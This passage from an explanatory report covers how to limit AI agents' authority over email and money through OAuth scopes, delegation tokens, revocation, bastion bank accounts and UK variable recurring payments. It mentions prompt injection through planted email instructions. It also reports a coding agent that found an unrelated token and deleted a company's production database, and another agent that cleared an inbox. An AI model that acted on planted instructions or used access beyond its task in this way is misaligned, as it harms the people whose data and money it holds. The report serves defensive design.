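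An agent with its own token no longer impersonates the householder, but the token's permissions can't be narrower than the scopes the service has defined.

### From request to expiry

Suppose the clinic arranges appointments by email, and the householder wants the agent to handle the correspondence through their Gmail account. With OAuth, the agent gets access in seven steps:

1. The agent's software sends the householder's browser to a Google page. The request identifies the software, the scopes it wants and the web address to return to.
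2. Google signs the householder in and shows a consent screen listing the scopes. The householder accepts or refuses.
3. If they accept, Google sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code. The standard recommends that the code last no more than ten minutes.
4. The software sends the code directly to Google's server and receives an access token.
5. Google may also issue a refresh token, which the software keeps so that it can get more access tokens later.
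6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to Gmail, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
7. The access token expires, after an hour in Hardt's example. The software presents the refresh token and receives a new access token with the same scopes or fewer.

The householder takes part only in the second step. The last two steps can repeat while the householder is asleep, for as long as Google accepts the refresh token, so pressing "Allow" once may authorize months of work. App stores once let a single password entry authorize later purchases in much the same way, although an OAuth consent screen lists the access being granted.

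The OAuth standard lets a service grant fewer scopes than the app requested, so a consent screen can have a separate checkbox for each requested scope. As with purchase approvals, this helps only if the agent can't reach the screen and press "Allow" itself.

### What Gmail's scopes allow

To do this job, the agent has to read the clinic's messages and answer them. Google's list of Gmail scopes includes these:

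| Scope | What it permits | What it means for the clinic job |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message | The agent can find the clinic's email but can't read it |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | The agent can read the clinic's email and everything else in the mailbox |
| gmail.send | Send email on the householder's behalf | The agent can write to the clinic, or to anyone else |
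| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | The agent can leave a draft for the householder, or send it without waiting |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email | The agent can do the whole job with one scope, across the whole mailbox |

The closest fit is gmail.readonly together with gmail.send. This is an improvement on sharing a password, because an agent with only these two scopes can't delete anything. It couldn't have cleared Summer Yue's inbox, for example. But it could read years of bank statements, as well as password-reset links, and send them to any address. These are also the two scopes a fraudster would need the agent to have in order to steal private material by planting instructions in an email.

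The householder might prefer the agent to write drafts for the householder to check and send. No Gmail scope covers drafts alone. The gmail.compose scope also allows sending, so the approval step would again be only an instruction to the agent.

Google's scopes for Gmail add-ons, which are small programs that run inside the mailbox, come a little closer. Some work only while the person is using the add-on. An agent with such a scope would be unable to search the mailbox overnight, but it would also be unable to answer the clinic then.

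Google checks the developers of apps that request the more powerful scopes. The scope for reading a mailbox is "restricted," so it requires extra verification, and a company that stores the data on its servers must also pass a security assessment. These checks may keep out dishonest companies, but an honest company's agent could still follow instructions that an attacker planted in an email.

### Why a scope can't name the clinic

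In OAuth, an app requests scopes as a list of text strings separated by spaces, and each service decides what its own strings mean. The standard defines no string or separate field for a purpose, a recipient, an amount or a number of uses.

Scope strings also only add access. A token permits everything that any one of its scopes permits, so Google can't narrow gmail.send by adding a second string that means "only to the clinic". It could define a new string that means "send to this clinic", but it would need one for every address, or a private agreement with app makers on how to build the string from an address.

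Amounts and numbers of uses are harder to limit, because the service has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. An ordinary access token works any number of times until it expires. In the seven steps above, only the code is limited to a single use.

Limiting an agent's access by purpose is even harder. Gmail can detect that the agent has requested a message, but not whether the agent is moving an appointment or following instructions in a stranger's email. A service can only approximate a purpose by checking details such as the sender, recipient and date.

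One way around these limits is to put another program between the agent and the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such designs. In one, called SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of a single operation, and a custodian that holds the credential carries out only that operation. A custodian could hold the broad Gmail token and let the agent email only the clinic, without any help from Google. However, someone has to run the custodian, and anyone who broke into it would get the broad token.

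### Extensions to the standard

OAuth's maintainers have dealt with some of these gaps in separate extensions, which a service can adopt or ignore.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) replaces the bare label with a structured description of what the app wants to do. In its main example, the request states the type of action (starting a payment), the amount (123.50 euros), the payee ("Merchant A") and the payee's account number. The service shows these details to the user, who consents to that payment, and the service's servers then enforce the limits. A server must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognize, so it can't silently ignore a limit the app has added.

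If one description in such a request lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it permits all four combinations. An app that needs only to read contacts and change photos has to send two descriptions, one for each.

A mail provider could use the extension to define a permission to correspond with one party. The householder's request might give the clinic's address, the actions "read" and "reply", a maximum of five replies and an end date. But the extension's common fields cover only locations, actions, data types, identifiers and privileges, so the provider would have to define its own fields for the recipient and the maximum, and write the code to enforce them. App makers would have to learn the provider's format. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft, proposes a way for apps to discover these formats automatically instead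 of relying on separate agreements, as they do today.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. Otsuka and colleagues explain that an agent can present its own credential along with the user's token and receive a new token that names both. The "sub" field identifies the householder, and the "act" field identifies the agent acting for them. The clinic's log could then show which of the two cancelled an appointment. The standard also covers exchanges in which the agent impersonates the user, so a service that supports token exchange does not necessarily keep such a log. McGuinness (2026), in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to classify what kind of entity it is.

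An extension called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) moves approval to another device, so the householder doesn't have to be at the browser where the agent runs. The agent sends its request directly to the identity provider, the company that signs the user in. The provider sends a prompt to a device the user registered earlier, typically a phone, and issues a token only if the user approves. CIBA can also carry a structured description, so the prompt could show the amount and payee of an electricity bill instead of a vague request for "payment access". Otsuka and colleagues object that human approval can't keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make. This is a serious problem for a company with thousands of agents, but much less so for a household that pays one electricity bill a month.

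The fourth extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), gives apps a standard way to cancel their own tokens, for example when a customer uninstalls the app. Services that implement it must let apps cancel refresh tokens, and are advised but not required to do the same for access tokens. Users can also withdraw their consent at the service.

Whether the agent then stops immediately depends on how the service designed its access tokens. Some tokens are reference numbers that the service looks up at every request, so the cancellation takes effect the next time the agent calls. Others are self-contained and hold the scopes and expiry time in a form the receiving server can verify without contacting the server that issued them. This saves time, but the householder's cancellation doesn't reach the receiving server, so the agent can continue until the token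 expires.

With one-hour tokens, an agent can keep its access for up to an hour after the householder cancels it, and for half an hour on average if the householder cancels at a random moment. An agent can send a lot of email in that time. Five-minute tokens reduce the maximum delay to five minutes, but the agent must refresh its token twelve times an hour. A service could also use short-lived tokens for reading and check the current permission before every payment or outgoing message.

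*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user sign in again. This would be useful after someone breaks into the account. But for a householder who only wants to cut off one agent's access, it is nearly as blunt as changing the password, because their calendar app and everything else would lose access too.

### A delegation token for agents

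South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to combine identity, limits and revocation. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets a person sign in to one service with an account at another. The householder signs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues it a delegation. The agent's authority then rests on three tokens:

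- The user's ID token carries information about the householder and is no different from the one in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, states the limits and conditions such as an expiry time, and carries the user's digital signature.

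A service checks that the three tokens belong together before it lets the agent in. The tokens identify the agent as an AI and show whom it represents and what that person has allowed. The delegation token can also include an address where the service records what the agent does.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. A server can exactly enforce a resource limit such as "read and write only the files for this project", but a task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to translate into permitted operations. They recommend enforcing limits on resources and treating the task description as guidance for the agent. If someone tricks the agent, it can then do harm only with the resources it is allowed to use.

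Users could write these rules in plain language instead of code. In the paper's example, a user asks for the agent to have access to the directories for "projectAlpha" but not to the project's financial folders. A language model converts this request into a formal policy, which the user checks before it takes effect. For the clinic job, "Let it answer the clinic about my appointment" could similarly become an address, a date range and a maximum number of replies.

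South and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The model may mistranslate the request, and the user may miss the mistake. An attacker could try to inject text that broadens the policy. Users might have to sign in separately to authorize the agent at each service. The identity provider could follow an agent from service to service and build a detailed picture of the user's life. South and colleagues leave testing the translation step to future work, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would end up with the policy they meant.

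The design also works only if services support it. A delegation token can include a rule that the agent may email only the clinic, but if the mail provider still offers no scope narrower than gmail.send, it won't enforce that rule.

### When agents pass authority on

The criticisms published in 2026 mostly concern what happens after the user consents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation takes a single step, from the user to one app. But an AI agent may act days after the user consents and hand part of its job to another agent.

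Suppose the householder's agent passes the clinic correspondence to a scheduling agent run by another company. If it forwards its own token, the scheduling agent can read the whole mailbox, and its requests are indistinguishable from the first agent's in Gmail. The householder's agent should instead obtain a narrower token for the scheduling agent. Each agent in the chain can receive only permissions that the one before it held, starting with those the householder allowed.

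Services can't yet check this rule reliably. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that token exchange can list earlier actors inside a token but has no common rules for preserving or validating that chain of actors, and the draft proposes such rules. Comparing permissions is also difficult, because "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. The standard for structured requests has no general way to decide which of two requests is broader.

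Even a perfect check of each step would miss some excesses. If the householder's agent may spend $150 a week and gives three other agents $150 each, none of them has a higher limit than the first, but together they could spend $450. The grocer has to count all their orders toward one shared total. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identify two main unresolved gaps. One is aggregation bounds, or limits on what separately permitted actions can add up to. The other is checking authority at the moment an agent uses a tool.

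Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents are fixed once a service has issued it, while an agent's circumstances change. They propose that the service check each request against a current record of who has delegated what to whom, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". This objection applies most strongly to self-contained tokens. OAuth also allows tokens that refer to permissions stored on the server, which the service can tighten at any time. A service using these tokens could adopt much of the proposal without abandoning OAuth, though it would still need a record of the whole delegation chain.

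Revocation also has to pass down the chain of delegation. If the householder revokes their agent's access, the scheduling agent should lose the access it got from that agent, unless a spouse has separately authorized the scheduling agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent line of authorization to it remains.

An agent can also gain power from a permitted action. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to spend $20 on a rented computer that can only read certain data. The order, price and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. In another example, the agent gets a refund but keeps the credential that came with the purchase.

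Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource an agent acquires until a separate program has checked what that resource can do. In test cases they designed themselves, their prototype accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The protection works only if every new resource goes through the checking program. Gmail has a simpler version of this problem, because an agent given the gmail.readonly scope to read the clinic's reply can also read password-reset links.

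### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. A mail provider can let agents use its service by running an MCP server with tools such as "search mail" and "send message". Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

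For authorization over the web, MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth 2.0. Otsuka and colleagues describe three changes:

- The agent's software must protect the one-time code with a method called PKCE. It invents a secret, sends a scrambled version with the first request and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
- The server can't send an access token straight to the browser, where other programs might see it.
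- An app can't collect the user's password and trade it for a token, which Hardt's original standard allowed for highly trusted apps.

These rules make tokens harder to steal but don't limit what the tokens allow. Ibrahim and Li observe that OAuth 2.1 leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. An agent that reaches Gmail through an MCP server with the gmail.readonly and gmail.send scopes can still read all of the user's mail and send mail to anyone.

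MCP can also worsen the problem by putting many tools behind one login. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server can use every tool there without a separate credential check for each. A tool call also carries no reference to the consent that justified it, so it is hard to establish afterward whether the householder agreed. Developers can add their own checks for each tool, and a careful mail provider would at least separate reading from sending.

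### A theft and a deletion

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat tool from the software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites and connect to their customer records in Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thefts ran from August 8 to at least August 18 and potentially affected more than 700 organizations. The intruder searched the large amounts of exported data for passwords and cloud-access keys. Tokens for Drift's email feature also gave access to a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

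The companies had given consent to Drift, but the tokens also worked for the thief because nothing limited who could use them. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens bound to a secret key that the holder must use to sign each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would have helped only if Drift had kept the keys somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Limiting how much data a token could retrieve would have helped in either case, since a chat tool that looks up one customer at a time probably doesn't need to export entire tables.

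Salesforce could revoke Drift's access without cutting off other apps, but the revocation came twelve days after the thefts began.

The 2026 case involved a coding agent rather than a thief. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, on April 24. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was working on a task in a test environment. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

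When the agent ran into a credential problem, it decided to delete a storage volume and found a token in an unrelated file that would let it. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that the hosting company, Railway, gave no warning that the token could do anything else.

Abdelwahab describes the deletion from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was a long-lived credential for Railway's API, not an OAuth grant, and it had access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. However, the founder's token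 had to manage domains for live services, so restricting it to one project might not have been enough. It also needed permissions that allowed domain changes but not deletions.

Volume deletions through Railway's programming interface also took effect immediately, whereas a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. For some mistakes, a delay is better than an approval request because it works even if nobody was paying attention when the agent made them.

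### What a service would have to build

For the clinic job, a mail provider would first have to define a permission with fields for the correspondent, the actions, the number of messages and the end date, then check the agent's every request against them. The provider could limit search results to messages from the clinic, so that the agent never saw the rest of the mailbox. It should verify the sender by more than the displayed name, which a fraudster can copy. Even then, the provider would be wise to withhold password-reset links and login codes from agents.

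A grocer would need to keep a running total as well. Suppose the limit is $150 a week and the agent, or two agents working for the same householder, submits two $100 orders at the same moment. If the grocer counts only completed orders, the total is zero both times and it accepts both. It should instead accept a new order only if that order, plus the week's completed and pending orders, comes to $150 or less. The first order then reserves $100, and the second is rejected. The grocer also needs to recognize repeated requests, since an agent that gets no reply may submit the same order again. Later sections cover signed purchase mandates, which carry limits like these between companies, and company roles, which divide authority among people.

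Both services would have to name the agent separately from the householder in the token and in their logs, and tie the token to a key that only the agent's software can use. They would also need a page where the householder can revoke one agent's access, along with that of any agents it has brought in. When an agent asks to send, pay or delete something, the service should look up the agent's current permissions instead of relying on a self-contained token.

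When an agent asks for more than its permission allows, the service could ask the householder to approve that one request on their phone. A mail provider could also hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so the householder can stop one, much as Railway now holds deletions.

Existing extensions can do nearly all of this, but they can't reliably trace authority through a chain of agents. For consumers, the larger obstacle may be how a service presents the choice. Railway already had narrower tokens when PocketOS lost its database, but the broadest one was the easiest to get. If a mail provider's consent screen offered "this clinic only" underneath a preselected "all mail", most people would probably leave "all mail" selected.

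## One-way bank accounts and standing payment consents

An agent's spending is easier to limit than its access to email. A mail provider has to write new software before it can offer an agent a narrow permission, whereas a person can open a second bank account, keep a small balance in it and let the agent use only that account. Whether the limit holds depends on who can move money out of the main account, which in the United States depends largely on how ACH works.

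### Push and pull on the US bank network

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is a network for transfers between US bank accounts. It dates from the 1970s and processes payments in batches. Banks send files of payment instructions, called entries, to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or the Electronic Payments Network, which forwards each entry to the bank that holds the other account.

Nacha, which governs the ACH network, describes two types of entry in its guide *How ACH Works*. In a push, the payer's bank sends the money, as when an employer pays wages. In a pull, the payee's bank collects it from the payer's account, as when an insurer takes a premium. Most payment networks support only one of these.

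Suppose an electricity company pulls $140 from a householder's account. It gives its own bank the amount, the householder's account number and the routing number, which identifies the householder's bank. The entry travels through an operator to the householder's bank, which withdraws the $140 "without first asking the account holder", according to Lithic's *Intro to ACH*, a guide for software developers.

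The rules require a company to get a consumer's authorization in writing or in a similarly authenticated form, and to be able to produce proof within ten days of a request. But the company keeps that proof, and the consumer's bank doesn't check it before paying. Anyone who can get a company to submit an entry therefore needs only the routing and account numbers printed on every paper check.

*Anyone can pull funds from your bank account* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) describes a recent example. The blogger noticed that $1,000 had gone from their account to a nonprofit without their knowledge. An acquaintance with no access to the blogger's login had wanted to donate by bank transfer, to spare the charity the card fee, but mistakenly entered the account numbers from a check the blogger had once written them. An AI agent could make the same mistake with a scanned check it found in the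 mailbox.

### Return windows

The network's main protection is that the payer's bank can return a pull after the payment, which takes the money back from the collecting company's bank. Most returns are due by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement, according to *Customer Service / Operations Procedures* (2023), a set of instructions for bank staff.

Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims* explains that when a consumer says they never authorized a pull, their bank has about 60 calendar days from settlement to return it, and needs a written statement that the debit was unauthorized. For a business account, the bank has only the two banking days. After these windows close, the payer's bank can still claim the money from the collecting company's bank, generally for two years on a consumer account and one year on a business account. The company's bank can defend itself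 by showing that the payment was authorized.

Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* gives the example of a gym that takes $50 from a consumer's account without permission on the seventh of each month from January to June. The consumer doesn't open any bank statements until July 5. The bank can return the May and June charges, $100 in all, because they settled within the last 60 days.

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a different 60-day period starts when the bank sends the first statement that shows the charge. The bank therefore owes the consumer $150 for January to March, and the consumer is liable for the other $150. Whether a payment made by the householder's own agent would count as unauthorized is a separate legal question, but somebody has to read the statements either way.

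### Debit blocks and filters

*What Is ACH Debit Block?* (Moore, 2026) describes two products businesses can buy to protect their accounts before money leaves. A debit block stops every ACH debit unless the company contacts its bank in advance to allow a particular one. With positive pay, the company gives the bank a list of payments to accept, possibly with a cap on each, and the bank flags or rejects anything that doesn't match.

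A filter would suit a household with an AI agent. It could let the electricity company debit up to $250 at a time and refuse everyone else, even if the agent had given them the account number. But Moore describes positive pay as a service for businesses and says debit blocks are typically for business accounts too. For personal accounts, Moore suggests an alert for each ACH debit.

This division makes some sense, since a business has two banking days to return an unauthorized pull and a consumer has 60 calendar days. But an alert is useful only if the consumer reads it, and they then have to report the problem, sign a statement and perhaps manage without the money in the meantime. Banks already have the software for filters, so offering a simple version on personal accounts would probably take less work than most of the changes a mail provider would need to make.

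### The bastion account

Without a filter, a householder can protect the main account by keeping its numbers and login from the agent and having the agent spend from a separate account, informally called a bastion account. The householder transfers money into the bastion account, but the agent cannot use it to pull money from the main account.

One-way bank accounts predate AI agents. In Wallet Hacks' *How to Build A Bank Account Firewall*, the personal-finance writer Jim Wang describes connecting PayPal to a Capital One account that holds one dollar. He can transfer money between that account and his main account at Ally Bank only by starting the transfer from Ally, and the Capital One account has no record of the Ally account. A thief who got into Wang's PayPal account could reach only the dollar in the Capital One account.

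Wang also describes a case from April 2020 in which the US tax agency apparently withdrew $7,000 by mistake from someone who was due a refund. The withdrawal would have failed if the only account number the agency had was for a nearly empty account.

To set this up for an agent, the householder opens a spending account at a different bank, schedules a weekly transfer from the main bank, and gives the agent the login or card for the spending account only. Using a different bank matters because two accounts at the same bank often share a login.

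The agent still impersonates the householder at the spending bank, but now only for one small account. If nobody else uses that account, its statement is a record of what the agent paid. The householder can revoke the agent's authority by stopping the weekly transfer and moving the remaining balance out, without affecting the mortgage or anyone else's access to the main account.

### How much the agent can lose

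The most a householder can lose through a bastion account is the balance when things start to go wrong plus every refill that arrives before they notice:

maximum loss = starting balance + (refill × number of refills before discovery)

With $200 in the account, $150 added weekly and three weeks' delay, this comes to $200 + (3 × $150) = $650. The figure is the same whether the agent failed because of a misunderstanding, a software fault or a successful prompt injection, and it doesn't subtract any money the householder later gets back.

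Unspent transfers accumulate, as they would on the grocery card, so after ten weeks without spending the account would hold $1,700. Topping the account up to $200 each week would prevent this build-up, but an agent that emptied the account every week would then receive $200 each time instead of $150. The safest rule is to add at most $150 a week and never take the balance above $200.

| Weekly refill | Balance after ten weeks without spending | Most the agent could lose in the next three weeks |
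|---|---|---|
| Add $150 | $1,700 | $2,150 |
| Top up to $200 | $200 | $800 |
| Add up to $150, but never go above $200 | $200 | $650 |

An ordinary scheduled transfer sends a fixed amount, so the householder may have to apply the third rule by hand. This takes little effort and makes them look at the account before refilling it. If they check the week's payments each time and stop refilling the account when something looks wrong, the most they can lose is the $200 already there. An alert for every payment also helps them notice problems before adding more money.

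The limit applies only to the total, so an agent can still send the whole $200 to a fraudster unless the spending bank also restricts who can receive money.

### What breaks the limit

Linking the accounts for overdrafts is the easiest mistake to make. Many banks will cover a shortfall in one account from another the customer owns. One of Wang's readers kept most of their money in savings and paid bills from checking, but realized while describing this in a comment that their overdraft feature would transfer money to cover a mistaken withdrawal like the tax agency's. If the main account holds $8,000 and covers the spending account's overdrafts, an agent with a $200 balance can spend $8,200. An overdraft loan from the bank also raises the limit, because the householder has to repay it.

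Some cryptocurrency wallets have a similar feature. Base, a blockchain network developed by the exchange Coinbase, lets apps create sub-accounts, which it recommends for agents among other uses. According to Base's *Use Sub Accounts*, a sub-account that runs short can by default request money from the user's main account. The user has to approve the first transfer, and can at the same time grant a continuing permission that lets the sub-account draw on the main balance without asking each time. The app's developer can turn off the default funding by setting it to manual.

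Two-way links between banks also defeat the arrangement. If the householder adds the main account as an external account at the spending bank, the agent may be able to pull money from it, because anyone who can sign in to a bank can use the links set up there. A link set up at the main bank is safe, since the agent can't sign in there.

The Finance Buff, a personal-finance blog, says some banks, including Bank of America, offer a push-only link that can send money to another account but can't withdraw from it. With such a link set up at the spending bank, the agent could return leftover money but not withdraw more.

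Returned deposits are harder to foresee. Suppose the agent sells the householder's bicycle, and the buyer's $300 arrives in the spending account by an ACH pull. This brings the balance to $500, and the agent spends all of it. Two days later, the buyer's bank returns the pull because the buyer didn't have the money. The account is now overdrawn by $300, and the householder owes the bank that amount.

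ACH works on the principle that "No news is good news", as The Finance Buff puts it. The bank that submitted the pull learns of a failure but gets no confirmation of success, so banks often hold such deposits for a few days. If a bank releases the money early, the agent may spend it before the return arrives. A fraudster could send a deposit that will fail and ask the agent to refund part of it.

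The householder can reduce the risk by funding the account only with transfers started at the main bank, which debits the main account itself, and by having other people's payments sent to a different account. Nacha's *Request for Comment* proposes earlier deadlines for returns that a bank's software can decide without manual review, which would shorten the time that some deposits remain uncertain.

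### Prefunded pockets sold for agents

Some companies now sell accounts with this separation built in. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Bybit launches AI sub-accounts to ringfence trading* that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit introduced AI Sub-Accounts on May 25. The customer puts some assets in a sub-account, and the agent trades only there. The customer can turn off withdrawals and limit the assets held, transfers and leverage (trading with borrowed money).

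The agent can't move anything to or from other accounts. It reaches the sub-account only through Bybit's API. The sub-account has no login of its own, so nobody can sign in to it with a stolen password. The customer can watch what the agent does.

Bybit also requires all customers who connect an agent to use an AI Sub-Account instead of their main trading account, whereas Railway had left customers to choose the narrow token themselves. Bybit's requirement doesn't stop an agent from impersonating the customer in the customer's own browser.

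Disabling withdrawals stops an agent from sending its balance to a thief, but the agent can still lose all of it in bad trades. A thief who controlled the agent might also profit by trading against it at absurd prices. The cap on assets is therefore still necessary.

A shopping agent could use most of this design, but it couldn't buy anything with withdrawals turned off, because every payment is a withdrawal. It needs a list of people it may pay. Lightspark's *Introducing AI Agent Support for Grid Global Accounts* (2026) describes a system closer to what a household would want. Lightspark, a payments company, supplies it to firms that build apps on it. The user creates an "operating pocket" for each agent, with approved payees and caps per transaction, per day and per month.

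Payments above a threshold wait for the user's approval. The daily and monthly caps limit how much an agent can spend through payments below that threshold, which Amazon's $20 threshold did not do. Users can also let an agent send payments without letting it add outside accounts or fund itself, which addresses the problem of the two-way link. Lightspark's system checks these rules before a payment goes through.

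The announcement describes a pocket mainly as a set of rules over the user's account, so a mistake in those rules could expose more money than a separate account holding $200 would. Lightspark also warns that money deposited at its two partner banks is not eligible for FDIC insurance, the US government scheme that repays depositors when a bank fails. The lack of insurance may not matter to a household with $200 in a pocket, but it should concern one that has moved its savings there to keep them with the agent's money.

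### Payments as a way to govern agents

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that authorities could use such limits to control AI agents more generally. His post is on a blog where the Bank's staff publish personal views, so the proposal is not Bank policy.

Governments have tried to oversee the training of large AI models by monitoring advanced chips, which can be counted, detected and withheld, and come from few suppliers. Denton argues that payments share these properties. An agent that can pay can hire people, rent computers and buy advertising, so access to money makes it much more capable.

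Most payments pass through a small number of banks and card networks, which already have to watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. Authorities could use these institutions to cut off an agent or to impose milder controls, such as registering agents' wallets, capping their value and flagging unusual transactions. People would keep their freedom over their own money. Authorities could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

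Denton considers two objections. The first is that agents could use cryptocurrency to operate outside the banking system. Denton replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated institutions, that agents would need exchanges to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and that even decentralized networks tend to develop a few dominant firms. This reply is plausible for now, although several of the first accounts made for agents, including Bybit's, Base's and parts of Lightspark's, are cryptocurrency products. The second objection is that responsibility is unclear when an agent exceeds its authority. Denton leaves open whether it would fall on the person who deployed the agent, its developer or the platform that hosts it.

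Separate rules for agents are also hard to enforce, because banks must know which customers are agents. If a householder gives an agent their banking password, the bank treats the agent as a person, and strict limits on registered agents would give householders a reason to do this. Some banks already try to block agents, but their detection is imperfect.

Payment controls also don't limit actions that cost nothing. OpenClaw cleared mail from an inbox and the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database without buying anything, although Denton writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". Payment controls are a good approach for the grocery budget and the electricity bill, but they do nothing for the medical appointment.

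### Variable recurring payments in the UK

A bastion account limits how much an agent can spend but not whom it pays. The UK has a standard that limits both. It is part of open banking, which lets regulated companies start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, without knowing the password. With variable recurring payments (VRPs), a company can make a series of payments under a single standing consent, and the dates and amounts can change within limits that the customer's bank enforces.

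Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the standard that UK banks and payment companies work from, sets out the process:

1. The payment company asks the customer to agree to a named payee and account, a maximum per payment, a maximum per period, and an expiry date or none. The period can be anything from a day to a year. If the company fills in these limits itself, the customer must be able to change them.
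2. The company sends the customer to their bank, which shows the same limits and checks the customer's identity.
3. The company can then start payments whenever they fall due, without the customer being present.
4. The bank must reject any payment outside the limits, and any payment after the customer has revoked the consent there.
5. The company tells the customer about each payment once it has started it.

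The standard also covers a small risk in the second step. A phone can recognize a face so quickly that the customer approves the limits before reading them. The bank should therefore delay the face check or make the customer tap something first.

The standard also works around OAuth's coarse scopes. Under Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*, the payment company gets one broad scope called "payments", and a separate consent record holds the detailed limits.

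Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a payment company's guide for developers, gives a sample consent that allows £250 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month to one business for a year. This allows four maximum payments a month, so a lower monthly limit would be better for a customer who expects a single monthly bill. The monthly limit is prorated at the start, so if the customer agrees halfway through a month, it is £500 until the next month begins.

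Customers can revoke a consent through their bank or the business. According to Modulr, revocation stops further payments immediately and is irreversible, so a customer who changes their mind has to authorize a new consent. An agent that can't pass the bank's identity check therefore couldn't restore its own permission.

Variable recurring payments (VRPs) have weaker refund protection than Direct Debit, an older UK method that also lets a business collect varying amounts. Banks guarantee refunds for Direct Debit payments taken in error, but Plaid's *What are Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)?* says the guarantee doesn't cover VRPs.

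Customers must report an unauthorized payment made under a recurring payment consent without undue delay, and within 13 months at most, according to *Recurring Payments* by the payment company Yapily. Cancelling the consent doesn't refund earlier payments. Yapily tells customers to take complaints about goods or services to the merchant first.

### Where customers can use them

Most VRPs so far have moved money between a customer's own accounts, which the industry calls sweeping. Commercial VRPs, which pay businesses, are only now reaching the public. The UK Payments Initiative (UKPI), a company owned by banks and payment firms, launched a scheme for them on June 2, 2026. Its shareholders include Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Monzo, according to Scottish Financial News' *Major banks line up behind recurring payments alternative to Visa and Mastercard*.

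The first uses are payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial companies, according to The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme*, so the scheme covers an electricity bill but not a grocery order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates open banking, expects online shopping to follow once it has written longer-term rules, according to its *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025). When it announced the launch in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*, the FCA planned to consult on those rules by the end of 2026, if Parliament gave it the powers.

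Goods bought from a shop may not arrive, a problem that rarely comes up with utility bills. The bank can confirm that a payment went to the right shop for an allowed amount, but it can't check the delivery. UK Finance's *Industry Proposal for a Commercial Model for Wave 2 cVRP* (2026), which covers the next stage, includes a model for purchase protection.

Commercial VRPs also don't work with every bank, so Modulr tells developers to check which banks have enabled them and offer only those to customers. Firms told the FCA that commercial VRPs need to work with at least 75% of current accounts, on average, to reach scale.

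Chris Corbett of the payments company Plaid said at an industry conference in October that differences between banks in payment limits, standards and reliability were holding back payments from bank accounts in general. Open Banking Expo's *Open Banking payments face reliability and data barriers, industry warns* (2026) also reported that Emily Rayment of Open Banking Limited saw potential in payments by AI agents but said the industry still had to settle questions of consent and liability.

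Modulr's consent has fields for the payee, the limits, the type of business and whether the customer will be present when payments are made, but none for the name of an AI agent. If an agent asked the payment company to pay a bill, the bank's records would show a payment made without the customer present, much like an ordinary monthly collection.

### Paying the electricity bill

The danger in letting an agent pay the household's emailed electricity bill was a forged bill that redirected the money to a fraudster.

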